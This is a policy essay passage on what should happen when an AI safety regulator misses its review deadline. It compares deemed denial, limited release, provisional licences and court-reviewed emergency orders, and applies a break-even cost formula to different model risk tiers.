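Under deemed denial, the developer can appeal as soon as the deadline passes. The *Allegheny* ruling stopped FERC from postponing appeals indefinitely. Federal law has a similar rule for people injured by a government employee's negligence. They must first file a claim with the agency, but they can treat it as denied and sue if the agency doesn't resolve it within six months.

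That works well for injury claims because a court can decide for itself what a claim is worth. A court can't assess a model's safety for itself, so an AI statute should require the regulator to give the judge its results so far and a list of the remaining tests. The statute should also let the judge set a date for the regulator's decision. The developer would at least avoid arguing over the TRAC factors. But an overworked agency might let difficult applications expire, because doing nothing would clear its backlog without putting anything risky on the market.

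Another default is limited release to trusted partners, as happened informally with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. It also recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible.

The limit could apply to uses as well as customers. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, an emergency order can be limited to certain people, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. A review law could similarly let everyone chat with a model whose review is overdue, but let only approved partners have it act on its own.

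Limited release fails if officials choose the partners as they go along. Officials approved OpenAI's customers one at a time, an approach that makes favouritism easy and would be unworkable for thousands of companies. The criteria for choosing partners should be public. The limited phase also needs its own deadline, because officials will feel less pressure to finish once the most influential customers have access.

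A provisional licence lets the developer sell to everyone while testing continues, and the regulator can withdraw it. The FDA approves some drugs for serious conditions this way, relying on early evidence and requiring further trials. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not finish withdrawing its approval until April 2023.

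Switching off a hosted model is technically much easier than withdrawing a drug. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a July 2026 bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most powerful systems. The legal procedure for withdrawing a licence could still take years, as it did for the drug Makena. Congress could avoid that procedure by making provisional licences expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator confirmed them. But an agency that had missed one deadline might miss the next, and customers would then lose a product they were using.

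### Making the government persuade a judge

Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials in named offices could halt a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Even an understaffed agency could probably file a petition in three days, though finishing its tests might take weeks.

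The FRONTIER Act requires more of the developer, which has ten days to request a hearing before the Commerce Department. At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order, and must rule within 30 days of the request. Courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a developer could have to wait 45 days to go to court. It would then have to show that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

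The Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft gave developers more protection. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, if a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

ARI would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm before a court upheld an order. That seems reasonable for a model already on sale. It would work badly for unfinished reviews, because the regulator would have the least evidence about the models it had tested least, and those models would be the first released. At the end of a review period, the government might instead have to identify an unfinished test, explain how the result could change its decision, and commit to a completion date.

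### A break-even test for the default

Congress could choose among these defaults by comparing the cost of releasing a model at the deadline with the cost of holding it. Let *p* be the chance that further review would prevent a serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *D* the cost of the further delay. Releasing the model costs less only if

*p* × *H* < *D*

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 more days of review would cost $500 million and the harm would be $100 billion. The break-even value of *p* is then $500 million ÷ $100 billion, or 0.5%, so holding the model is worthwhile if further review has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the harm.

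The chance that more testing would lead officials to prevent the harm, *p*, is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. If there is a 2% chance that the model would cause the harm, a 50% chance that more testing would reveal the danger, and a 50% chance that officials would then prevent the harm, *p* is 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5%.

Every figure is open to dispute. Developers might say *D* is too low for a leading model, especially if it includes customers' losses. But when a customer buys from a rival instead, the developer loses far more than the country does. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, would presumably add political harm, since it expects any regulatory choke point to become a tool of political power. Supporters of a pause, such as Sanders and Casar, would count the delay itself as a benefit, which could make *D* negative.

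A much smaller *H* is also defensible. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophe as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If *H* is $1 billion, the break-even chance is 50%, and nearly every model would be released on time. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction would consider any such figure far too low, and for them even a tiny *p* would justify a hold.

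Nobody has measured *p*, the chance that extra review of a model prevents a disaster. The FDA researchers who concluded that drug dangers "are not discernible" before marketing would probably expect extra weeks to achieve little, while the GPT-4 tester who described discoveries two months into testing would probably expect them to achieve more. Experience won't settle this quickly. If a regulator reviewed 20 models a year and *p* was 0.5%, extra review would prevent a disaster only about once a decade.

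Limited release can be better than either extreme. Suppose it costs $200 million in lost sales and benefits instead of $500 million, and leaves 10% of the risk in place. Both numbers are invented. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| *p* | Full release | Limited release | Full hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 210 | 500 | Full release |
| 0.5% | 500 | 250 | 500 | Limited release |
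| 5% | 5,000 | 700 | 500 | Full hold |

With these numbers, limited release has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.2% and 3%. Good-faith estimates of *p* could easily differ by a factor of ten, so a default that works tolerably well over a wide range is attractive.

### Risk tier, open weights and staffing

Officials shouldn't redo this calculation for each late application, because they could choose whatever numbers gave the answer they wanted. Congress could use it once to set a default for each class of model. The table compares full release with a full hold. For hosted models, it also allows for the harm that a later shutdown would avert, if testers kept working after the deadline:

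| Case | *D* | *H* | Harm averted by a later shutdown | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update, hosted | $50 million | $1 billion | 80% | 25% |
| New frontier model, hosted | $500 million | $100 billion | 80% | 2.5% |
| The same model with open weights | $500 million | $100 billion | None | 0.5% |
| Open weights, with review taking three times as long | $1.5 billion | $100 billion | None | 1.5% |
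| Model that could help cause a pandemic | $500 million | $1 trillion | None | 0.05% |

A minor update to a hosted model could reasonably go out at the deadline under a provisional licence. Limited release suits a new hosted frontier model. It isn't really possible for open weights, because one leak would make the release permanent, so a deemed denial with a quick appeal suits them better. The developer could still offer a hosted version in the meantime. Deemed denial also suits a model that might help cause a pandemic, even if it is hosted, because a shutdown would probably come too late.

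Poor staffing makes holding a model look worse in this calculation. If a queue makes 30 days of testing take 90, the loss from delay triples but the testers learn nothing more. The break-even chance rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the formula favours releasing some models that a better-staffed agency would have held.

Congress should respond by funding more testers early, not by choosing a more permissive default. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government can't build this kind of expertise in days or even months. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a similar complaint about the leading House bill.

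Sexton recommends a budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI, $85 million more than it has now. If delaying one model for 30 days costs $500 million, that increase equals the cost of about five days of delay.
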